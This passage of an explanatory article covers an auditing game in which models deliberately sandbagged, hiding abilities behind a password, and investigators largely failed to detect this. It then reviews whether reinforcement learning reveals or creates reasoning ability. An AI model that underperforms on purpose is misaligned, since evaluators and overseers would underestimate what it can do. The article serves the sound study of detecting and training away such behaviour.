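| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

To win, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the others, so its figures probably exaggerate its confidence. Even so, it was wrong about four of the five models in the first round, and it would have deployed only Cedar. Yew was a weak model, but the team had expected it to be stronger and thought it was hiding its abilities.

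In the second round, the team trained each model it had time for on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming, but the researchers did so afterwards, and Oak gained about 35 points. Training on one demonstration of the task restored full performance wherever a model was sandbagging.

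But some innocent models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team went on suspecting it. The control, a small Llama model that the team knew to be innocent, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, and they could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. (The team also stopped training at the point where each model did best on the test, which may have inflated all these gains a little.)

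Oak's gain is hard to interpret too. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so about 22 points of the gain from the demonstration went beyond the ability the first team had hidden. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold. The password score therefore measures what the model can do under one condition, and the model may do better under another.

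Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging, because training worked more reliably than detection. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that perfect demonstrations are hard to produce for open-ended work. The institute still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

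### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When training raises a model's score, it may have revealed an ability or taught one, and it is harder to tell which with training than with a prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with translation prompts. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator only brings out an ability it already has, whereas pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt supplies the knowledge.

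Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest looking at what the model could produce before training with limited attempts and search. Training elicits an ability if it makes such outputs more frequent, and creates one if it lets the model produce new outputs within the same limits. Either can happen whether the model learns from examples or from rewards.

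They use a standard result for reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. At the ideal end of such training, the probability of each output is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would now be right about 96% of the time. One that was right once in a billion attempts would still be right only about once in 45,000.

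### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The main dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

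A trained model can score higher than the original on pass@1 but lower on pass@64. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10% and its average pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, both averages become 50%.

With so many attempts, some successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that the models rarely got right. The original model had solved 25 of these problems and had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24. The trained model had also solved 25 and had a properly reasoned solution for 23.

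*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two small Qwen models. Du and colleagues took 29 school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. This was not a hard test, though, because the original model already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that this kind of training adds essentially nothing new, but its reported drop in pass@64, from 0.667 to 0.633, is a difference of one problem out of 30.

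There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can enable models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, it solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed only one that the starting version solved. However, the gap shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen model couldn't fully solve any puzzle from one artificial family in 128 attempts, but solved them all after training in stages.

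Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had better control over what their model had already learned because they trained it from scratch. The small model was trained on puzzles with invented rules for replacing strings of letters, such as turning "dff" into "b". At the two hardest levels, it solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, which had not appeared in its earlier training.

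But the harder problems differed from the easier ones only in length. Solving them one replacement at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model was allowed to write. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved some of them, so the new ability was at least partly an ability to find shorter solutions.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of its attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem in 17% of its attempts. The improvement comes entirely from greater reliability at steps the model could already do. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained models on single steps in invented systems of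 algebra, then gave them problems of two to five steps. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the single steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

They count this as a new capability because the original model fails even after many attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. In such cases, whether training has added an ability or made an existing one more frequent depends on how many attempts the test allows.

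Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a model no useful signal from a problem if all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds of training that each began with a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the original models' level. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ability, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can solve.

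Researchers who study models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end.

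Short training on ordinary mathematics problems seems mostly to increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find. Longer or staged training can do more, especially when a task combines steps the model can already manage. Almost all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the strongest models, which are trained for much longer.

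### Data, transfer and controls

An evaluator can't always make hundreds of attempts at every item. Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway and colleagues do this with a quantity called excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Each ℓ is the model's loss on a training example just before it learns from that example. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so it is large when the model gave that answer a low probability. L is the finished model's average loss on new items, and n is the number of training examples. In an invented case, four examples with losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and a final loss of 0.5, give an EDL of 5 − (4 × 0.5) = 3 bits. By the same measure, a model that averages a loss of 1.5 bits over 1,000 examples and reaches the same final loss has learned 1,000 bits.

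*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and many kinds of task. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and a single example was often enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

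If a model needs only a little training data to show an ability, that doesn't prove it already had the ability. One demonstration was enough to teach a model a winning sequence at tic-tac-toe. Cai and colleagues used only about 60 teacher solutions per model, but they then used reinforcement learning on many more problems. EDL also depends on the training method, and it includes what the model learns about the format unless the evaluator measures the loss on the answer alone.

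Transfer to other tasks is a second kind of evidence, because solutions to algebra problems can't teach a model biology. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, gained 17 points on the hacking test after training on one science question. Oak gained nothing on the hacking test from training on other tasks, although it had the ability, so a lack of transfer doesn't show that an ability is missing. Transfer also doesn't always mean that training only revealed an existing ability, since a model can apply a newly learned method to other tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and it used them on a type of problem that its training had never required.

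Training a control model on the same demonstrations can show how much they improve a model that isn't hiding anything. But a control may have been underperforming for ordinary reasons, as the small Llama model perhaps was when it gained 10 points. A stronger model may also learn more from the same demonstrations than a weak control. The best control would be a copy of the tested model without the ability in question. Researchers can approximate this in experiments by varying what a model knows beforehand, but someone testing a finished commercial model usually can't.

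None of these tests is conclusive, so it makes sense to use all three and to report the score at several amounts of training. A risk assessor may not need to settle whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. If training on one demonstration makes a model good at hacking, anyone who can download and train the model can do the same, but most attackers could not if it took 100,000 expert solutions.
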